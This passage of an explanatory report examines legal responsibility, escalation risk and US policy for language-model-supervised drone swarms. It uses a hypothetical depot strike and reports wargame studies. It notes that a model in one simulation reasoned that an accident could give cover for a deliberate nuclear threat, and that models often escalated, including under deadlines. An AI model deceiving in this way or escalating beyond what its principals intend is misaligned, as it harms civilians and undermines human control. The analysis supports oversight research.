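| Operator | The summary, but not that one vehicle was a minibus | Whether to approve, reject or open the videos |
| Developer | The model had read orders too broadly in one test mission out of 50, and the army knew this | The model's training and the design of the summary |
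| Approving official | The test results, from a range with no civilians | Whether the army could use the system, and on what conditions |
| State | Everything its officers and officials knew | Training, rules and the number of reviewers |

The radio link worked throughout, and no part of the system broke down.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes under a treaty called the Rome Statute. Article 30 of the treaty normally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

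Knowing that harm might occur is not enough. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that this standard excludes recklessness, which means foreseeing a possible harm and accepting the risk. The International Criminal Court applied this strict reading in its case against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader.

The depot commander knew of a roughly 2% risk that the model would read the order too broadly, which is far from knowing that it would. Over 200 such missions, the army should expect about four misread orders, with a 98% chance of at least one. The commander could then be almost certain that some mission would go wrong, but not know which. That probably wouldn't satisfy Article 30 either, because a prosecutor has to prove intent for a specific attack. The same is true of ordinary bombing, where commanders also know that some bombs will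 miss.

National courts can often convict people for recklessness or negligence. But a lower standard may not help much, according to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, which summarises research by the lawyer Marta Bo. She argues that in most cases where people and machines share the targeting, even a person's acceptance of a foreseen risk could be hard to prove, because autonomy changes what the people involved can know.

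### The commander and the operator

The case would be simple if the commander had wanted everyone in the depot dead. Murdering civilians with a swarm is legally the same as murdering them with a rifle, and the Rome Statute also covers people who order a crime.

Without that intent, a prosecutor might turn to command responsibility. Under Article 28, a military commander is guilty of crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. But Article 28 applies only if the commander's forces committed a crime, and the operator thought the targets were military. The model can't have committed one either, because it isn't a person and has no guilty mind. Rethinking SLIC, a research project on secondary liability for international crimes,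 discusses this kind of problem as a "liability gap". Judges can't easily close the gap, because Article 22 forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, sees less of a problem because people still decide how to program a weapon and where to use it, even if nobody controls a particular attack. If an operator uses a weapon that can't tell civilians from fighters in a place where the two are mixed, the operator has committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and so has any commander who ordered it.

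That example is easier than the depot case, where the model had read 49 of 50 test orders correctly. The Rome Statute also has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, so an ICC prosecutor would have to show that the commander directed the attack at civilians, or launched it knowing that the harm to them would be clearly excessive.

The operator has a stronger defence than the commander. Article 32 excuses a person whose mistake of fact means they lacked the required intent or knowledge, and this operator believed all 12 vehicles were military. An operator who never opens the video is therefore safer in court than one who opens it and sees the minibus. A court could infer that the operator deliberately avoided the truth, but 40 seconds for 12 vehicles is just over three seconds each, which looks more like overload.

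Suppose the operator does open the video after approving the batch, sees the civilians with 20 seconds left and fails to call the drone back. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes another article by Bo about a similar case, in which a weapon programmed to attack military targets such as tanks targets a bus full of civilians. Whether failing to stop it is a crime depends partly on how the law defines the offence. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a person can apparently commit a crime by inaction only if the offence requires a particular result. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, the offence requires death or serious injury, so inaction could count. The Rome Statute instead prohibits conduct, such as directing an attack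 against civilians, and it is harder to argue that someone who only watched was directing one.

### The official and the developer

The official who approved the system relied on tests with no civilians present, and that mistake affected every later mission. According to Schmitt, the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive required American officials to verify, among other things, that certain autonomous weapons had been tested in realistic conditions and that trained operators could readily understand the interface before the weapons were fielded. An official who skipped these checks might lose their job but would probably not face an international trial. To convict someone of aiding a crime, the ICC must find that they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A civilian superior is liable for subordinates' crimes only if the superior knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded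 information that clearly pointed to them.

Senior officials might never have reviewed the depot system. The 2012 rules generally let forces use semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators select the targets, without that senior review. The operator's approval button could therefore have exempted the system from the closest scrutiny, even though the approval turned out to be nominal.

The developer is also hard to hold criminally responsible. The ICC can try only human beings, so it can't try the company. Schmitt would hold a programmer accountable for designing a system to commit war crimes, but this developer disclosed a known weakness to the army.

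Product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, is much weaker in war than in civilian life. In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over design defects. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government didn't. The developer in the depot example could point to its warning to meet the last condition, but "interpret the commander's orders" may not be precise enough to meet the first. The families would also have to bring a claim from a war zone, probably without access to the model or its test results.

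### The state

The Rome Statute doesn't affect the responsibility of states, which is separate from any individual's guilt. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do in a conflict, even if software chose the target, and it may have to pay compensation for violations.

A civilian's death is not automatically a violation, however, so the families' lawyers would have to identify a rule that the army broke, most plausibly the duty of precaution. Schmitt argues that verifying a target requires full use of any sensors that could improve identification, and sometimes sending another drone to look. At the depot, video of the minibus was available with one click. Unless the launchers were about to leave or fire, the army probably breached that duty, even if nobody committed a crime.

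The state's responsibility is hard to enforce because international courts generally need the state's consent to hear a case, and foreign courts usually treat its military operations as immune from lawsuits. Compensation also doesn't punish the people who made the decisions.

### The responsibility gap

*The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) warns that legal and moral responsibility may diverge when AI takes part in judgments about values. A court might acquit the depot commander even if most people think the commander did wrong. Some philosophers go further and argue that certain machines would create a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible because nobody controlled or foresaw it.

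Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the usual way of dividing blame, in which someone who uses a candle properly and burns down their house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A manual gives the operator control over a machine by describing what it will do. This way of dividing blame fails for machines that keep learning in use, because no manual can describe what they will do. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour.

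A language model may not fit this argument exactly, since developers usually fix its parameters before release and it doesn't retrain itself after each mission. But nobody can predict how it will interpret every order. An operator who reads in the manual that the model "may misread vague orders" learns about the risk but gains little control over it.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses the gap to argue against using such weapons. He argues that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death, and that the programmer, the commander and the machine all fail this test. Programmers aren't to blame if they disclosed the risk, or if the machine's own experience shaped its choice. Commanders are responsible for a stray artillery shell because they accepted that risk when they fired, but Sparrow thinks this reasoning doesn't apply to a weapon that really chooses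 its own targets. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it can't suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be blamed.

Sparrow had in mind machines that act for reasons of their own, such as one that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He accepted that the weapons of 2007 were still like artillery, and a model that misreads one word seems closer to artillery as well. He also thought requiring human approval would avoid the problem for a while. But he recognised that a version of it remains when fighter pilots rely on AI to mark aircraft as friend or foe. If the marking is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for the shot. The depot operator, who relied on the model's summary, is in much the same position.

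Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, replies that the commander has enough control. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations where they gave the order, and in none where they didn't. The depot commander controls whether the swarm goes out, and therefore whether anyone near the depot is exposed to the risk, but not whether the swarm hits the minibus, because the model would usually have read the order correctly. Himmelreich compares this to a killer whose machine picks one of two victims at random. The killer is plainly responsible for the death, despite not controlling which of them dies.

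The killer wanted someone to die, but the commander didn't want to harm civilians. Himmelreich therefore adds the case of a mountain-rescue leader who orders a risky rescue in which the climber and a ranger die. The leader has to explain the decision, and perhaps apologise, but deserves blame only if it was reckless or negligent. By the same reasoning, the depot commander must answer for sending an armed swarm to the edge of a town with a three-word order, and is also to blame if a careful officer would have specified "launchers" in the order.

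This reply seems right about control, but Himmelreich sets aside what the commander knew, which matters more at the depot. By his definition, the operator controlled the deaths more directly than the commander did, because rejecting the batch would have saved the people in the minibus. But the operator lacked information and the time to get it. If the developer had hidden its test results, the commander would have lacked information too. With a supervised swarm, then, the gap comes more from people who exercise control without knowing enough than from machines that escape control.

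Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, proposes sharing responsibility through the chain of command. At the depot, that could make the commander answerable for the vague order and the official for accepting weak tests. But each share may then look too small to punish. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, insists that responsibility must not be diluted in this way, but adds that commanders can also do wrong by refusing AI that would have reduced the harm to civilians. If the alternative was to shell the whole depot, the minibus would probably have been hit anyway, and the swarm may have been the better choice.

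### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame often falls on the person nearest to the accident. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can protect a technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power plant, where operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, and managers had left a recurring blockage in the pipes unresolved for weeks. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported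 that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking had been disabled.

The operator doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits and press coverage focused on the manufacturer. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of investigation, and that operators could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain.

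The depot operator is more exposed to blame, because the videos were available. The army could say that the operator should have checked, although nobody can open and properly watch 12 videos in 40 seconds. Commanders may be in a similar position. The Cove complains that Australian commanders must answer for recommendations from AI that they didn't build or review and can't fully audit.

Elish studied public blame rather than legal liability, and a few well-known accidents can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. The operators at Three Mile Island did make serious mistakes. So did the depot operator, who could have rejected the batch or asked for more time. But it would be unfair to end the investigation without asking who designed the "approve all" button and how many targets the army expected one person to review.

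### A vague order and an exact record

The language model makes intent harder to prove because the commander chose the purpose of the attack but not the 12 targets, and the operator approved the targets without knowing what one of them was. If an officer had drawn up the list, a prosecutor could ask them what they thought "clear" meant. A model can answer too, but its answer may not be the real reason for its choice.

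A dishonest commander who wanted to destroy everything in the depot could give a vague order, let the model interpret it broadly, and later claim to have meant only the launchers.

Yet the same system could produce better evidence than a human headquarters, where much of the discussion goes unrecorded. A complete log would contain the commander's exact words, the model version, the tasks it created, the summary on the operator's screen and the time of each click. The Cove proposes that units record each AI-derived strike, including the model used, its confidence and the checks people made. If the depot log showed that the commander had read a plan listing "one minibus, occupied" and let it proceed, the claim of a misunderstanding would fail. A record of three earlier missions in which the model had treated "clear" as "destroy everything" would also make that claim much less believable.

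Investigators could repeat the order using the same model and inputs. If the model targeted the minibus in 95 of 100 runs, a prosecutor could argue that this would happen "in the ordinary course of events", provided that the commander knew how the model behaved. If it did so in only two runs, the deaths would look more like an accident. The test would need the original version of the model and the drones' original data, and the army would control both.

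A log can also make the crumple zone worse, because an entry like "Approved after 40 seconds" is easy to find and understand, while the reasons the operator had only 40 seconds may be spread over years of budgets and staffing decisions.

### Are rules about individual intent still enough?

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the laws of war treat each attack as the result of a distinct decision, while a swarm's attack emerges from many sensors and machines. He adds that commanders are unlikely to be prosecuted for unforeseeable killings by a weapon that nobody could observe at the time. He wants states that use unpredictable weapons to have enforceable duties, and the companies that build those weapons to be liable.

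The depot case supports part of his argument. There was no jamming and a person approved the strike, yet an ICC prosecution would probably fail. Lowering the standard from intent to recklessness might allow a court to convict the commander, who knew about the test results, but probably not the operator.

He goes too far, though, when he describes the soldier who makes a deliberate choice as "quickly becoming an obsolete legal fiction". People made several deliberate choices at the depot, and a log could identify them. His hardest case is the strike on Zaporizhzhia, where he says the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Even there, people chose the petrol station. If it was a civilian object and they knew it, that choice could be a crime whether or not they intended anyone to die.

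Accidental killings also went unpunished long before AI. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) disputes the view that such gaps are unavoidable in war, whether or not the mistake involves AI. Rules about intent are still needed for commanders who use a swarm to commit murder, but they do little to deter an army from deploying one carelessly. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's proposed duties on states seem more useful for that, because the state decides how many targets each operator must review. Company liability would matter most if a developer had concealed a fault. At the depot, where the army ignored the developer's warning, it might mainly shift the cost away from the army.

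### Civilian liability

Civilian law depends much less on intent. If a fire service tells a swarm to "clear the depot" of debris after a flood and a drone drops a beam on a worker, the worker could usually sue the service for negligence without proving that anyone meant to cause harm. The worker might also have a product-liability claim against the drone's manufacturer or the software's supplier. None of these defendants could argue that the injury was a lawful accident of war.

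The person nearest to the machine may still carry much of the responsibility. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, and Elish reports that courts have consistently upheld this even as autopilots have taken over more of the flying. The official probable cause of the Orlando accident was also the pilot's error, although investigators faulted the company too.

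Civilian law can also compensate people before anyone settles who was at fault. Matthias notes that societies already use insurance and taxes to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. A city could require anyone who operates a rescue swarm to carry insurance that pays an injured worker promptly, and leave the insurers to argue over whether the commander, the operator or the software's supplier should pay.

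## Could AI-supervised swarms start or widen a war?

Suppose the launchers in the depot example had escaped into a neutral country, and the model had interpreted "clear the depot" as an order to chase them. The strike could then have brought that country into the war, although nobody had decided to attack it. That would be escalation, which is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether intended or not.

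AI-supervised swarms could contribute to escalation in four ways. They might act faster than leaders can follow, or exchange fire with another automated force. Other states might misread what they do, because nobody can tell whether a person ordered it. Governments might also use force more readily when no crew is at risk. Most of the evidence comes from wargames, and the language models in them usually play national leaders, a very different job from supervising a swarm.

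### Faster than leaders can follow

Leaders don't follow every strike in an ordinary war, but they expect to decide on the ones that could change its course, such as an attack across a border. Those decisions can take days. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, notes that the recorded meetings of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis ran to 43 hours. A swarm making five strikes a minute would make 50 in the ten minutes it might take to reach a minister by phone.

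Some Americans call combat that outpaces human control "hyperwar", and Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity". The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) warns that people might lose control of escalation in such a war and find it harder to end.

An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan, which sorts military AI by how quickly it must decide, rates the risk of escalation from large swarms as probably lower than that from cyber defences and missile interceptors. Those systems must respond at machine speed, while large swarms are slow enough for people to take part in the decisions. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour, for example, needs six minutes to cover ten kilometres. The danger grows if commanders remove the approval step to save time, or if the other side's force is automated too.

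### Two automated forces reacting to each other

Some analysts fear a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate fighting into a wider conflict before anyone can intervene. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses this risk. The name recalls the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped to send American share prices down and back up within minutes. Nobody can halt two opposing armies the way a stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone.

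A simple model shows when such an exchange would grow. Suppose two swarms face each other across a border, and every five seconds one of them answers the other's last action with *r* times as much force. After *n* exchanges, the force used is

*F*ₙ = *F*₀ × *r*ⁿ

where *F*₀ is the first action.

| Response (*r*) | After 10 exchanges (50 seconds) | After 20 exchanges (100 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.11 times the first action | 0.01 times |
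| 1.0 | the same | the same |
| 1.2 | 6.2 times | 38 times |

If the first action used ten drones, the tenth reply would use 62 with a setting of 1.2 and one with a setting of 0.8. Neither setting looks extreme, and an officer who chose 1.2 might consider it firm but measured.

The two sides may also respond differently, and whether the exchange grows then depends on the product of their multipliers. If one side answers with 1.5 times the force it receives and the other with 0.6, the product is 0.9 and the exchange dies out. One restrained side can therefore stop a spiral, but against an opponent that answers with 1.2 times the force, it has to answer with less than 0.83 times.

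An exchange can also grow when neither side means it to. Suppose both armies set their software to match an attack exactly, but each overestimates the attack by 20%, perhaps because its sensors count some drones twice. Each response is then 1.2 times the size of the attack that prompted it.

This model leaves out most of what would matter in a real clash. Supplies are limited, and if each side had 100 single-use drones, the side that started would run short after about 40 seconds. Drones also need time to arrive. At 100 kilometres an hour they cover only about 140 metres in five seconds, so a five-second cycle suits jamming or launching interceptors better than striking distant targets. With five minutes between replies, the same ten exchanges would take 50 minutes, long enough for someone to call the other side. The model also treats force as a single number, so it can't represent a change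 in kind, such as the first strike on a nuclear-armed state's radar. It also leaves out the people who might stop the exchange or make it worse.

### Not knowing who ordered it

When a crewed jet crosses a border, the other side usually assumes that the pilot meant to cross or made a mistake. A drone may have crossed because a person ordered it to, its software chose the route, it broke down, or someone jammed it.

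Countries near Ukraine already face this problem with drones that nobody has described as part of a swarm. CBS News' *Concern of Ukraine war spreading as Latvia says drone shot* reports that defenders shot down a drone over Latvia in June 2026 and that Latvia blamed Russian electronic warfare. If jamming pushed the drone off course, nobody chose to send it into Latvia.

In September, NATO jets shot down a drone over Lithuania, the first shot down in the country's airspace. *NATO jets down drone over Lithuania* (Dapkus, 2026) reports that it probably came from Belarus, probably carried explosives, and flew along the edges of populated areas for about 30 minutes. The authorities did not say whose drone it was or what it was for. In November, jets tried twice to shoot down another drone over Lithuania and failed, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*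 (2026).

None of these incidents led to fighting between NATO and Russia. In September, officials had time to track the drone and could say they needed to investigate before assigning blame. They might have been less patient with 50 drones arriving together, because a coordinated group looks much more like a deliberate attack.

A language-model supervisor would add another possible explanation. If a swarm crossed a border because the model had enlarged its search area, the army that launched it could truthfully say that no person had ordered the crossing. The other government would have little reason to believe this, because an army that had ordered the crossing would say the same thing. The swarm's logs might prove the claim, but few armies would give an enemy records of how their weapons make decisions.

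### When no crew is at risk

UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may make it politically easier for governments to use force, because governments see them as less risky. The usual reply is that, for the same reason, a government that loses a drone can more easily choose not to retaliate.

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, accepts both points. He expects states to use drones more often than crewed aircraft, but to retaliate less when they lose a drone. Losing a drone does little damage to a country's forces and angers leaders less than the death or capture of a pilot.

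Two incidents in 2015 fit his argument. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the shootdown. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison is imperfect, since a second shootdown in two months might have angered Russia more than the first even if the jet had been uncrewed.

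Lin-Greenberg therefore ran wargames in which national security professionals responded to the loss of an American military aircraft. He randomly varied whether the aircraft had a crew but kept the rest of the scenario the same. The games supported his argument, as did survey experiments with military officers.

In the best-known real case, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth $130 million, in June 2019. "We had nobody in the drone," President Trump said, adding that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". But he also wrote at the time that he had called off air strikes on Iran ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that 150 people might die. The United States came close to retaliating even though Iran had hurt no Americans. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) therefore seems to go too far in concluding that the incident didn't start a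 broader war because the aircraft was a drone.

Lin-Greenberg's argument about countries that lose drones does not cover countries that drones attack. In January 2024 a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. Within a week the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, according to US Central Command. An armed swarm can easily cause this kind of incident, even with no crew aboard.

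Drones can increase the total risk of escalation even if they make each incident less likely to escalate. For example, if they triple the number of incidents and halve the chance that each one escalates, the expected number of escalations rises by half.

### RAND's wargame with autonomous systems

The four mechanisms can also combine, as they did in a wargame that RAND, an American research organisation, ran for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). People played China, the United States and its allies in a future East Asian conflict where all sides had many autonomous systems. The article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the players' moves.

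China's AI told one destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed. China then began a submarine campaign to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship was sunk. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Nobody had died so far. Japan and the United States then decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed submarine. China answered with a large missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew with casualties. When the game ended, the American side was considering an attack on China's aircraft carriers.

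This partly contradicts the idea that governments can safely leave losses of uncrewed systems unanswered. Each loss was easy to accept, but together they led to an attack on people. Uncrewed targets may also have seemed safe to attack, which gave China more chances to go too far.

RAND reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but the turning points in the published sequence of moves seem to have been slower, human judgments. The American players misunderstood an unusual blockade, and then Japan and the United States lost patience and chose to sink the submarine.

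According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND considered escalation less likely when people make most of the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when machines decide and the forces at risk are mainly human. A swarm with an attentive operator fits the safer arrangement, but less so if the operator approves whatever the model proposes. In RAND's wargame, however, the safer arrangement left Japan and the United States reacting to China's moves. A commander who felt they were losing the initiative would be tempted to give the software more freedom.

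One game can't show how likely any of this is, and different players might have ignored the destroyer. People also had to imagine how the AI would behave. RAND's players used their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, which suggests another way to misjudge an opponent. One side may switch a swarm to automatic as a warning, and the other may take it as preparation for an attack.

### Language models as national leaders

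Later, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues let five language models make the decisions themselves in simulations with eight invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear strikes.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The first version of the paper stressed considerable agreement between the models and the experts, while later summaries emphasise that the models could be more aggressive. Both can be true if the models made similar choices to the experts in most cases but more aggressive ones in a few. The models in both studies are long out of date.

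Payne's simulation, published in February 2026, drew the most attention. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear-armed state, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each of four levels of escalation.

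| Model | Nuclear signalling | Battlefield nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

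Time limits seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every match against another model when there was no deadline, but in games with a deadline it used battlefield nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

The rules of Payne's game also encouraged players to escalate, which in the reaction model above means responding with more force than they received. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game.

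Under another rule, a nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side responsible learned that the escalation was unintended. This is a good way to test misread signals, and the models sometimes tried to exploit it. Claude suggested in its reasoning that an accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

The accident rule also caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne's chart counts these as GPT-5.2's own actions. Payne explains in the text that GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level both times, but in some footnotes he still writes that it "chose" all-out war. The 14% in the table therefore comes from accidents that escalated choices that were already extreme.

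### Criticism and later tests

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that researchers can learn from such games how language models behave, but little about human crises. They suspect that the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve at length, and there is much less writing on how to back down or accept defeat.

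League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, offer a different explanation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. They simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed states whose AI players set their own goals. The players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. The players also wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so League and Dawson can't say which difference from Payne's game mattered.

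A much larger test produced far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to single multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

The length of Payne's games explains part of the difference. They lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of games that long. GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, used them in 64% of Payne's games. His scoring rule and the back-and-forth with an opponent may explain much of the rest.

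Jensen and colleagues also found the models inconsistent. They asked each question five times, and the five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that results can also depend on small details of a simulation's design, and that this sensitivity varied between models.

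### How much this says about swarms

None of these studies put a language model in charge of a swarm or let an operator refuse the model's proposals. A swarm's supervisor chooses search areas, drones and perhaps targets, but it can't threaten a nuclear strike or offer to negotiate. Payne's 95% therefore can't be used to estimate how often such a model would start or widen a war.

Some of the patterns could still matter. If League and Dawson are right that goals cause escalation, their finding is not very reassuring for swarms, because a swarm always has a goal. An order such as "Destroy the launchers before dark" also sets a deadline, the condition under which GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most. A model given that order might follow a launcher across a border or treat a lorry as a target on doubtful evidence. Even a small decision like that could have large political consequences.

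A language model might also respond to the same attack with restraint in one run and more force in the next, so neither the commander nor the enemy could rely on its past behaviour. With ordinary software, an engineer can look up how it is set to respond and test that setting.

Language models could also affect escalation by advising leaders, which is closer to what the games tested. A swarm's supervisor might even contribute to that advice, for example if a minister reads a model's summary of what the enemy's drones did before deciding how to retaliate.

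### People escalate too

A fair comparison has to include how people behave in the same position. *The Coming Storm* reports that in crisis games CSIS ran with human players, most participants felt a pull to escalate even though they expected little advantage from it. Of the language-model studies described here, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues compared models directly with experts. Payne's study had no human players, so nobody knows how often people would have used nuclear weapons under his scoring rule.

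Machines don't panic, whereas the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification under stress. But Johnson (2020), who studies AI and nuclear strategy, argues that replacing human empathy and intuition in strategic decisions would be destabilising. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and the Soviet leader Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack this restraint. His deadline games also suggest that a model can become much more aggressive under time pressure without feeling anything.

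These replies support using software to identify aircraft and track drones more than they support letting it decide how to respond. In 2019 Trump had time to ask how many people the planned strikes on Iran would kill. If two automated forces had responded to each other every five seconds, they would have completed 120 exchanges in the ten minutes left before the strikes.

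## What do laws, military policies and suppliers' terms require?

No rule now in force clearly forbids a language model from proposing a list of targets for an operator to approve by pressing one button. In the depot example, the model proposed 12 vehicles that way and the operator approved them in 40 seconds. The laws of war can still make a particular attack unlawful, and American policy sets conditions for testing weapons and training their operators. The clearest limit comes from OpenAI, which reportedly restricted its part in the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest to translating commands, which excludes proposing targets.

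| Rule | Status | Would it forbid batch approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | US military policy | No, if the batch is a discrete group that the operator selects |
| Senate committee's draft for 2027 | Proposed law | No, but it would require records and a way to stop the attack |
| Laws of war | Binding | Not as a method, but they forbid skipping feasible checks |
| Red Cross recommendations | Proposed to states | Probably not |
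| Geneva talks | No agreed instrument | No |
| British policy | National policy | Not expressly |
| Chinese position | Diplomatic proposal | No |
| OpenAI's reported limit | One company's role in one contest | Yes, for its own model |
| Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons | Company terms, which the Pentagon rejects | Probably not |

### Appropriate human judgment

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires these systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate" or mention a human in the loop.

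That omission was intentional, according to Horowitz (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. His Pentagon office rewrote the directive, and he complains that even senior officials cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that doesn't exist. The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon and does not restrict research or prototypes. In his account, it requires an informed human decision before the use of force.

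Horowitz's first example is Phalanx, a gun that has defended American warships since 1980. A person normally controls it, but the operator can switch it to automatic when too many missiles arrive at once. People exercise judgment when they authorise the gun and switch it on. He applies the same reasoning to a future uncrewed aircraft that a commander sends to attack enemy bombers and that then fires without further human approval.

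This is easier to accept for bombers than for vehicles near a town. Horowitz thinks autonomous weapons are more plausible on a "cleaner" battlefield, and he expects an autonomous tank to need much more oversight. At the depot, the commander decided that the launchers were worth attacking, but nobody decided that the minibus was. Under Horowitz's approach, a commander must answer for the attack, but nobody has to consider each target.

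A Pentagon official added to the confusion by telling NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may be true if it means that someone always authorises the mission, but most people would take it to mean that someone approves each strike, which the directive doesn't require.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The depot case supports at least part of that criticism. The directive lets an operator select "specific target groups", and twelve particular vehicles in one depot could count as such a group. The operator's single click would therefore probably count as selecting targets.

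The strongest objection to the depot arrangement under the directive is that the interface must help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions", and an on-screen summary of "12 vehicles" that omits the minibus hardly does that. But the directive sets no minimum time per target and no maximum batch size, so a reviewer could fail the depot system or could decide that a link to each video was enough.

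The directive also may not cover the language model. It applies to weapon systems and excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapons, so an army could describe the model as planning software, even though it sends its plans to armed drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that runs the kill chain as a weapon system itself. That seems right for a supervisor that proposes targets, since its mistakes can kill people even if the drones work perfectly.

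### Reviews, exemptions and waivers

Many autonomous weapons need two extra reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and another before forces can use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

The officials must confirm, among other things, that the weapon can keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Before the weapon is fielded, the officials also check that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour.

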